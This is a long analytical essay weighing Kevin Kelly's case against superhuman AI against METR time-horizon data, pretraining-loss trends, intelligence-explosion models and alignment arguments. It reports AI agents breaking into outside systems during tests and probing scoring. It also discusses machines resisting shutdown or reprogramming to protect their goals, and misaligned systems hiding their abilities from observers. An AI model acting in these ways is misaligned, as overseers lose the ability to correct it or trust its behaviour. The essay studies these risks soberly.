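But the email doesn't say how much more a machine can do at each level. If each level lets it handle problems ten times as large, the size of the problems it can handle grows as fast as the budget. Even if progress is steady rather than exponential, a machine three levels below people would catch up in nine years.

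### Why the unit matters

Suppose a chess program gains 100 rating points a year on an opponent who never improves. The usual formula for expected scores gives these results.

| Years | Rating lead | Points won for each point lost | Share of all points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 | 91% |
| 6 | 600 | 32 | 97% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 | 99% |

For the same program, the rating lead grows in a straight line, the ratio of points won to points lost grows exponentially (doubling about every 14 months), and the share of all points won levels off.

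Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no scale like Celsius, on which every degree is the same increase in temperature. Without one, nobody can say for certain that a model was a big leap, that AI is improving exponentially, or, as Kelly claims, that it isn't.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures AI progress in hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and times them. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times, and fits a curve of the form

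P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, P is the agent's chance of success, and *β* sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is *h*, since P is one half when *t* equals *h*.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

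For models released from 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Progress then sped up. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024. METR revised and enlarged its task set in January 2026. From the new estimates, *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

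The measure then began to run out of hard tasks. On 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. GPT-5's horizon would have to double 2.8 times to reach 16 hours. Models would get there in spring 2027 if each doubling took seven months, or around June 2026 if each took three and a half. The timing of the warning therefore fits the faster trend much better.

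In November, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

METR's formula measures a task's difficulty by the logarithm of its length. If a model's ability on that scale rises by the same amount every month, its time horizon is multiplied by the same factor every month. So the time horizon can grow exponentially while AI adds one of Kurzweil's levels at a time, provided each level doubles the length of the tasks AI can manage.

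### What the critics say

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) checked the assumption about difficulty on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Among tasks of two to 30 minutes, length made almost no difference to how hard a task was for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains, so some of the early growth was less impressive than it looked. The assumption held up fairly well for longer tasks, which matter most for recent models.

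METR (2026) timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the others. It also acknowledged that the growth rate depends somewhat on which tasks it includes.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differed a lot. Passing an automatic check doesn't guarantee that the work is useful. METR's *Notes* reports that the people in charge of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests.

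Judgement may be improving more slowly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet people share METR's time horizon chart as if it covered all office work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people posting screenshots of it to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce.

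Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. His measure is the length of task that models finish 80% of the time. For the same models, the forecast task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models on 1 September 2026, he extrapolates a task length of 26.7 hours. By his ratios, the internal figures were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

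This gap alone doesn't show that growth isn't exponential. If the horizon for real work were always one fortieth of the benchmark's, both would double at the same rate. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Five months is a short period, and staff may hand over harder tasks as models improve. But if the gap keeps growing, METR's doubling time will be a poor guide to ordinary work.

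### Pretraining loss

Another way to measure progress is to test how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

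Researchers expect loss to fall slowly. It tends to follow a scaling law such as

*L* = *L*₀ + *a*/*C*^*b*,

where *C* is the computing power used in training and *L*₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of computing can remove. If *b* is 0.05, ten times as much computing removes only about 11% of the rest. This is close to Kelly's picture of exponential inputs and modest outputs.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for AI companies and gave OpenAI's figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, plotted the results for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times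 as fast. Based on the scaling law, one would expect a slowdown.

If these are natural logarithms, perplexity was on course to halve about every 31 years, and is now on course to halve in less than five. Kelly wrote in 2017 that AIs were not getting twice as smart every three years, or even every ten. Measured by perplexity, that was still true from 2022 to 2025, while METR's time horizon was doubling every seven months or faster.

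The break has several possible explanations. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and released the benefits of two years of human research at once. The timing fits, since an OpenAI executive had described a model from about March 2026 similarly. If gw is right, the rate should fall again once the backlog runs out. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that Toby Ord suspected the break was a measurement artefact. The blog doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

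Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model could do far more.

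Other measures differ on when progress sped up, or whether it did. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indexes, ECI and MCI, show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how well models use extra output tokens. The research group Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in three of its four metrics, around the time companies introduced reasoning models. A single straight line best fitted the fourth metric, which gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

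METR has given Kelly roughly the evidence he asked for. The time horizon it measures has doubled at fairly regular intervals for years, and the intervals have recently shortened. That makes his phrase "no matter how you measure it" false today, although METR's data begin in 2019, two years after he wrote it. But the measure covers a narrow range of work, and doubling the time horizon isn't the same as doubling intelligence. An S-shaped curve looks exponential until it starts to flatten, so the trend can't show how long the doublings will continue.

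### When would self-improvement explode?

Kelly mocks the idea that a machine will think hard and invent a smarter machine, which will think harder and invent an even smarter one. Whether this loop speeds up depends on how much each improvement speeds up research and how much harder the next one is to find.

Suppose the first doubling of an AI's ability takes 12 months, and each further doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before. The table gives the length of each doubling in months.

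| Research speed after each doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| 1.5 times as fast | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 times as fast | 12 | 15 | 18.8 | 23.4 | 29.3 |

The top row shows an intelligence explosion. All the doublings, however many there were, would fit within 48 months, so a physical limit would have to stop the process. The middle row shows ordinary exponential growth. In the bottom row, AI keeps improving itself but takes longer each time, so self-improvement can be real without causing an explosion.

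Kelly says that inventing new kinds of mind also takes experiments, data, trial and error, and "weird lines of questioning". He is very likely right. But an AI that can write and run code can do much of this itself, so the self-improvement loop doesn't have to rely on thought alone, though it does need computing power.

### Would research run out of computing power?

Suppose a laboratory has a fixed number of chips for experiments but can increase its AI thinking to *N* times today's amount. If thinking is a poor replacement for experiments, the speed of research might be

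2*N* / (1 + *N*)

times today's. A hundred times as much thinking would then make research 1.98 times as fast, and no amount could make it more than twice as fast. If thinking is a fairly good replacement, the speed might instead be

((1 + √*N*) / 2)²

times today's, and a hundred times as much thinking would make research about 30 times as fast. Economists call the two inputs complements in the first case and substitutes in the second.

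The evidence on which case is closer to reality is weak. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu studied four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. They estimated that computing power and researchers were substitutes in one version of their model, but complements in a version that allowed for the growing size of the largest experiments. So the same data can support either an explosion or a serious bottleneck.

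Some ideas also work only at large scale, so small experiments can miss them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in one 100,000 times larger. If companies stopped adding chips, they would no longer get the extra benefit that comes with scale. Davidson accepts that this makes an explosion driven by software alone less likely. But he guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, before scale has changed much, and concludes that the effect is small. He asks companies to publish data that would test this.

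Time could also be a bottleneck. According to gw, outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months. If every new generation needed such a run, there could be at most three or four generations a year, however fast the AI researchers thought. But companies can improve a model between those runs, for example through reinforcement learning.

METR tried to measure the speed-up directly in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The trial was a small pilot on one well-defined task. It did not test choosing research ideas or waiting for large training runs, where bottlenecks are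 most likely.

### What the laboratories report

The strongest evidence of faster progress comes from Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

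That conclusion is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) says METR had no decisive evidence of what caused the acceleration. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

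Forecasts based on this kind of evidence differ widely. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own opinion, and she had not seen the unredacted report. Nine months earlier, a METR researcher had used a simple model to predict that AI would automate 99% of AI research in about 2032. Cotra's extrapolation depends on the top row of the table above holding, and one doubling of the pace of progress can't show that it will.

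The speed-up looks even larger when measured by the amount of code written. Anthropic says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. At OpenAI, agents can do some well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, though people still choose the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that AI research has "many potential bottlenecks", so overall progress probably won't keep up with measures such as the number of experiments.

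Google's data support the same conclusion. At Google, the models in Naam's comparison reliably finished only short tasks, so people presumably still supervise much of the work.

Pachocki had suggested that companies adopt common limits on loss and pass each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's loss curve. He wrote that self-improvement must not go ahead without human oversight when so much about alignment is still uncertain.

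But Kaplan also saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. According to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's concerns, companies could instead try to get more out of reinforcement learning, or spend the time finding better ways to train models. Reinforcement learning would let AI keep improving while its loss stayed the same, much as OpenAI's models did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

### Growth that people can't follow

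*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* concedes that Kelly is probably right about the lack of evidence for an exponential curve, particularly since lasting improvement presumably needs more hardware. Kaura replies that growth doesn't have to be exponential to be dangerous, because roughly linear or irregular improvement could still outpace people's ability to track it.

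For example, suppose an AI produces 500 code changes a week and increases that number by 200 every month. A team of reviewers can check 1,000 a week and increases its capacity by 50 every month. Both numbers grow linearly, but the reviewers fall behind in the fourth month. After a year, the AI is producing 2,900 changes a week and the reviewers can check only 1,600. They could use AI to help, but then they would have to trust that AI.

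Kaura adds that a misaligned system would have reason to hide its abilities until it had a decisive advantage. Progress that took years could then look sudden to observers.

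## Would the danger go away if Kelly were right?

Harris had Kelly on his podcast in July 2017 and told him that most of the essay's claims "don't actually touch what concerns me", which was the alignment problem. Harris would worry about a very capable machine with slightly wrong goals no matter how many dimensions its intelligence had or whether it thought like a person.

Felten made the logical half of this reply on the CITP blog. He quoted Kelly's two lists, called them "all fine", and pointed out that superintelligence could still exist if all five assumptions were false and all five claims were true. The assumptions describe a machine that is humanlike or unlimited, and a machine could outperform people without being either.

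This shows only that Kelly's claims don't rule out superintelligence. Felten was almost certain that it would come eventually, quite possibly within his readers' lifetimes, though he didn't think it was imminent. But he didn't argue that it would be dangerous, and a machine could outperform everybody while doing exactly what people asked. Harris needs a further argument that gives a reason to be afraid even if Kelly is right about everything.

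### What the worry depends on

The argument has three premises.

1. Power: an AI system, or a group of them, becomes good enough at the abilities that give control over people and resources.
2. Goals: the system pursues something that conflicts with what people want.
3. Correction: people fail to notice and fix the problem before the harm is permanent.

If all three premises are true, people lose control of something and can't get it back. The premises don't include human-like thinking, infinite intelligence or exponential growth, and they don't require the machine to be better than people at everything.

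Russell defends the goals premise on the grounds that engineers usually give an AI a fixed objective, which it pursues even in ways they failed to foresee. He says social media programs meant to increase clicks learned to do it by manipulating what users wanted. More intelligence would not correct the objective. In Russell's example, making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it start refusing addresses divisible by 17. Bostrom argues more generally that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis.

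Some invented numbers show how the premises combine. Suppose the power premise has a 60% chance of being true. If it is true, there is a 40% chance that the goals conflict, and if they do, a 25% chance that people fail to correct the system in time. The chance of all three is

0.6 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.06,

or 6%. If Kelly's claims halved the first and last of those figures, the risk would fall to 1.5%. So he could be right about a great deal and reduce the danger substantially without removing it.

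### Checking the five claims

The table shows whether each of Kelly's claims, if true, would weaken each premise.

| Kelly's claim | Power | Goals | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Smarter than humans" means nothing | No | No | No |
| No mind is general-purpose | Only if power takes many abilities at once | No | A little, if specialised AIs can act as guards |
| Human-like thinking costs too much to run | No | No, and it may strengthen the premise | No |
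| Intelligence has limits | Only if the limit is near the human level | No | Only if the limit is near the human level |
| Progress takes more than intelligence | It delays the danger | No | Yes, by giving people time |

None of the premises uses the phrase "smarter than humans", so the claim that it means nothing doesn't affect them. In *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, Kaura is not reassured by hearing that a machine merely has a different thinking style. Calling human thinking merely different doesn't protect Russell's chimpanzees either.

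If minds can't be general-purpose, a single machine might lack some ability it needs to gain power. But it might not need many abilities. Kaura suggests that the list of problems trivial for a machine but impossible for people would not have to grow very long to become worrying. Several specialized AIs could also supply the missing abilities between them, and Kelly expects hundreds of kinds of AI.

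Kelly's claim about cost may even help his critics. If silicon minds are bound to be unlike ours, as he believes, they are less likely to share assumptions that people never think to spell out. Kaura argues that values obvious to humans would not necessarily be obvious to a nonhuman mind. Kelly could reply that an alien mind would also lack human vices, such as the urge to dominate. LeCun, whom Russell quotes, has argued that AIs won't have an instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell answers that a machine would protect itself anyway, because it can't achieve its objective once someone has switched it off.

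A limit on intelligence matters only if it is close to the human level, and Kelly offers no evidence that it is. Even if the limit were that low, a company could run thousands of copies of a machine no cleverer than its staff.

Kelly's best answer to the worry is his claim that progress takes more than intelligence. A machine that had to build factories, mine materials and run experiments would need months or years, and people might notice. It would also depend on people to keep the power stations running and replace broken chips. Kaura concedes that the physical world is slow, and that explosive growth in it would take "some pretty complicated postulations". But a machine that seemed friendly and useful could get people to do much of the building for it, and they would have plenty of time to respond without knowing they needed to.

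Some ways of gaining power, such as breaking into a computer or persuading someone to send money, are also much faster than work in biology because they don't require waiting for cells to grow.

None of the five claims weakens the goals premise. Kelly seems to accept it, at least as a possibility, because his closing paragraphs discuss the need to work out how to give AIs values that match ours. There would be no such need if a match were guaranteed.

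### Can people just reprogram it?

Kelly discussed goals and correction mostly outside the essay. In a 2023 Noahpinion interview, *Kevin Kelly, editor, author, and futurist*, he said it is not difficult to program ethical guidelines into AIs, since "it is just more code". He thought the hard part was that people don't agree on what the guidelines should be.

He is right about the disagreement, but the remark about code doesn't describe how companies make language models. Developers mostly shape a model's behaviour by training it on examples and rewarding the answers they like. They can write down a rule and train the model to follow it, but they can't read its billions of parameters to check whether it learned that rule or another that gave the same answers in training.

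Kelly had discussed correcting AI before the essay, in *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. He said AI was improving steadily but not exponentially, which would give people decades to deal with any problems. He called the fear of extinction "an engineering problem". He argued that if AIs made decisions people regretted, people would change the algorithms, just as they keep correcting one another's mistakes, and that the whole world would be watching.

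Kelly found it hard to imagine an AI locking its makers out. In his view, engineers would have no reason to build a system that nobody could alter, and building one that nobody could hack would be an incredible feat. He also couldn't see what an AI would gain by making itself unalterable, and thought it could just as easily decide to let anyone change it.

Those two outcomes are not equally likely for a machine that plans ahead. Suppose its only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. If engineers give it a new goal, it will calculate fewer digits, so it has a reason to stop them. It has an even stronger reason not to let strangers edit its program. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, and Russell uses it to explain why "we can always just switch it off" is not a safe plan, since a superintelligent machine would already have anticipated that.

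Russell's argument assumes a machine with a fixed objective and enough foresight to defend it, but he doesn't think people have to build such machines. He considers the risks "neither minimal nor insuperable" and wants researchers to stop building systems around fixed objectives. He and Kelly both see the problem as one for engineers. Russell thinks engineers need to solve it before the machine is very capable, while Kelly expects them to fix each fault as it appears.

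Kelly also wrote in the reply to Lanier that, as far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted. That is no longer true. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated in August and found that hundreds of agents had joined in, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test was scored. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned but found no attempt to hide it.

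These incidents were a long way from a takeover, but they showed that a system with very uneven abilities can cause harm, since breaking into a computer doesn't require being able to load a dishwasher. They also showed agents pursuing something their makers didn't want. People were too late to prevent the break-ins, but the agents didn't stop anyone from investigating them afterwards. Kelly's method of fixing faults as they appear can work for harm of this kind, but not when the first mistake is permanent.

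### The machine Kelly had in mind

Kelly was arguing against something narrower than Harris's worry. He ends the essay by denying that any AI will be "an instant god solving major problems in a flash". Some people had described a machine rather like that. The Singularity Institute's scenario went from a clever program to nanotechnology in days, and some of the Asilomar speakers thought human-level AI could become superintelligent about as quickly.

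Speed made it easy to believe that people couldn't correct a dangerous machine. If it went from harmless to unstoppable over a weekend, they would have no chance to correct it, and nobody would have to explain how it had fooled them. Kelly's point about calendar time is a good reply to that scenario. If the change is slower, anyone predicting danger has to explain how a machine could avoid correction for years. Kaura's explanation is that it would hide its abilities and grow faster than people could track. That could happen, but more has to go wrong than in the weekend scenario. Kaura isn't certain either, and describes sitting on an "increasingly uncomfortable fence" about the worst predictions.

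Kelly still objects to the all-or-nothing tone of the debate. In September 2026 he told Gilman that people talk as if AI will either make us immortal or kill us all, "which seems kind of silly to me". He calls himself a "protopian", someone who expects the world to improve unevenly and to acquire new problems as it does.

The view he was mocking still has serious supporters. That same week, according to Gilman, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction this decade above 10%. Gilman agreed with a critic who thought the number had no real basis. But Hubinger studies these systems for a living, so Kelly can't dismiss the fear as one only outsiders hold.

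### Two asteroids

Kelly compares superhuman AI to an asteroid strike, which would be catastrophic but shouldn't govern city planning. Two years later, Russell also used an asteroid, but to argue for preparing early. If astronomers found a large one on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution, because nobody could say in advance how long it would take.

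Kelly and Russell each compare AI to an asteroid, and each chose an example that suits his argument. Kelly's asteroid is one nobody has seen and probably isn't coming, while Russell's is already on its way. They disagree mostly about which asteroid AI resembles, and neither example can settle that.

Kelly's comparison works only if the risk from AI is extremely small. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs arrives very roughly once in 100 million years, so the chance of one in a given century is about one in a million. The 1.5% in the example above, which already allows for Kelly's claims, is 15,000 times higher. That figure is invented, and the true one could be far lower. But Kelly can't assume it is as low as the asteroid risk, which astronomers can estimate by counting craters and tracking orbits. Nobody has a comparable method for AI.

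Russell says the right time to start worrying about a problem, even an uncertain one, depends on both when it will arrive and how long a solution will take. If a dangerous machine is 50 years away and preparation takes 30, people can safely wait 20 years, but if preparation takes 60, they are already ten years late. Kelly's claims, if true, push the arrival date back, but they don't address how long preparation will take.

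With a real asteroid, an early start also makes the job much easier. To turn a direct hit into a miss, engineers would have to shift the asteroid's path by about 6,400 kilometres, the radius of the Earth. By a simple estimate, a push 50 years before impact would need to change its speed by about 4 millimetres a second, while a push one year before would need about 20 centimetres a second. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its speed by nearly 3 millimetres a second, so engineers could almost manage the earlier push on an asteroid of that size, but not the later one.

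Alignment research may not offer the same advantage. Asteroids follow known physical laws, but someone who began preparing for dangerous AI in 1969 would have studied programs very different from today's language models, and much of the work might have been useless. Kelly told Noahpinion that people can't work out what a technology will do by thinking and talking about it, and have to see it in use. This is his complaint about thinkism, applied to safety. It is a fair warning about research on machines that don't exist yet, but it has less force now that researchers can experiment on capable models.

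The bigger problem with both analogies is that people are building AI, whereas nobody is building the asteroid. Russell made a better comparison in his reply to the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who had likened worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell said AI companies were behaving more like people who planned to move the human race to Mars without considering what it would breathe there. As with AI, people can decide how fast to go to Mars, or whether to go at all.

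This also affects what Kelly's analogy implies for policy. City planners can ignore asteroids because their decisions don't make a strike any more likely, but the way AI companies design and test their systems determines the risk from AI. Kelly agrees that engineers should build friendly AIs, so he must think the risk should have some influence on AI development, but he doesn't say how much.

### What Kelly has said since

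People still use the essay's arguments, Kelly most of all. In 2023 he told Noahpinion that AI was underhyped in the long run and would change society more than fire or electricity did. But he expected thousands of kinds of AI, which would be "partners, assistants, and pets, rather than gods".

Kevin Kelly wrote *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (2025) as a memo in November 2024 and posted it on The Technium nine months later, when he thought it still held up. The memo repeats much of the essay in shorter form, including the claim that only the inputs to AI are growing exponentially. Kelly says the real harms so far are "almost nil" and concludes that "We have time." He accuses "doomers" of believing the industry's hype and objects to regulating imagined harms.

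Regulating only in response to real harms makes sense for a technology whose early accidents are small, but less sense if the first clear evidence of danger might be an accident too severe to recover from. His other reason for calm, the lack of any exponential growth, had also weakened by the time the memo was posted, because METR had published its time horizons in March 2025, after the memo was written.

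Kelly described AI in stronger terms in The Technium's *Three Modes of Cognition* (2026), which says that the knowledge and reasoning of language models already "greatly exceeds the capabilities of humans". This is consistent with his earlier essay, because he is comparing people and machines on one kind of thinking. He says AI still lacks a good sense of the physical world and can't learn continuously from its mistakes, which is why it "can't hold a real job". He expects the next sudden jump in ability when someone solves continuous learning. He doesn't mention that this would also make correction harder, since a system that keeps learning could change after its makers had finished testing it.

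*Slop Style*, a late 2026 post on The Technium, comes closer to contradicting the essay. Kelly admires AI-made music videos about scientific papers, which he says take at least five kinds of expertise, from understanding the science to choreography. He calls this "a job for a superhuman" and predicts that a single AI will be able to make a feature film. In 2017 he expected a mind with many skills to be mediocre at all of them.

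Kelly still doesn't expect one machine to rule. In "Swarm Intelligence", a post published on The Technium on 12 October 2026, he imagines the world in 50 years. He thinks "one huge AI in the sky" is less likely than a vast network of small AIs, some no smarter than an insect and others mathematical geniuses. He expects people to notice this network about as often as they notice air.

If Kelly is right, no single AI will have all the power, and some AIs can keep watch on others. But on The Technium, he writes that he expects the swarm of AIs to contain scams, parasites and hostile hacker agents, and to behave in ways that none of its members would alone. He thinks it could collapse suddenly and that no company or government will control it. He also admits that people have no practical way to assign blame when harm comes from many AIs interacting. He proposes managing the swarm like a garden,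 with fences, permissions and isolation, and with something like an immune system to catch dangerous agents.

Even if Kelly is right that no single AI will satisfy the power premise, a group of AIs could. The group would probably be harder to correct than one machine, because a company can withdraw a faulty model from its own data centres but nobody could withdraw the whole group.

In another recent post on The Technium, Kelly says he would much rather have a billion AIs running the world than three or four, because that would spread power more widely. He estimates that the cost of a given level of AI ability halves every six or seven months. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $100 to $700 in ten years. Almost anyone could then train a model as capable as today's best, with whatever goals they liked, and people would have to rely on the immune system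 Kelly describes to stop the dangerous ones.
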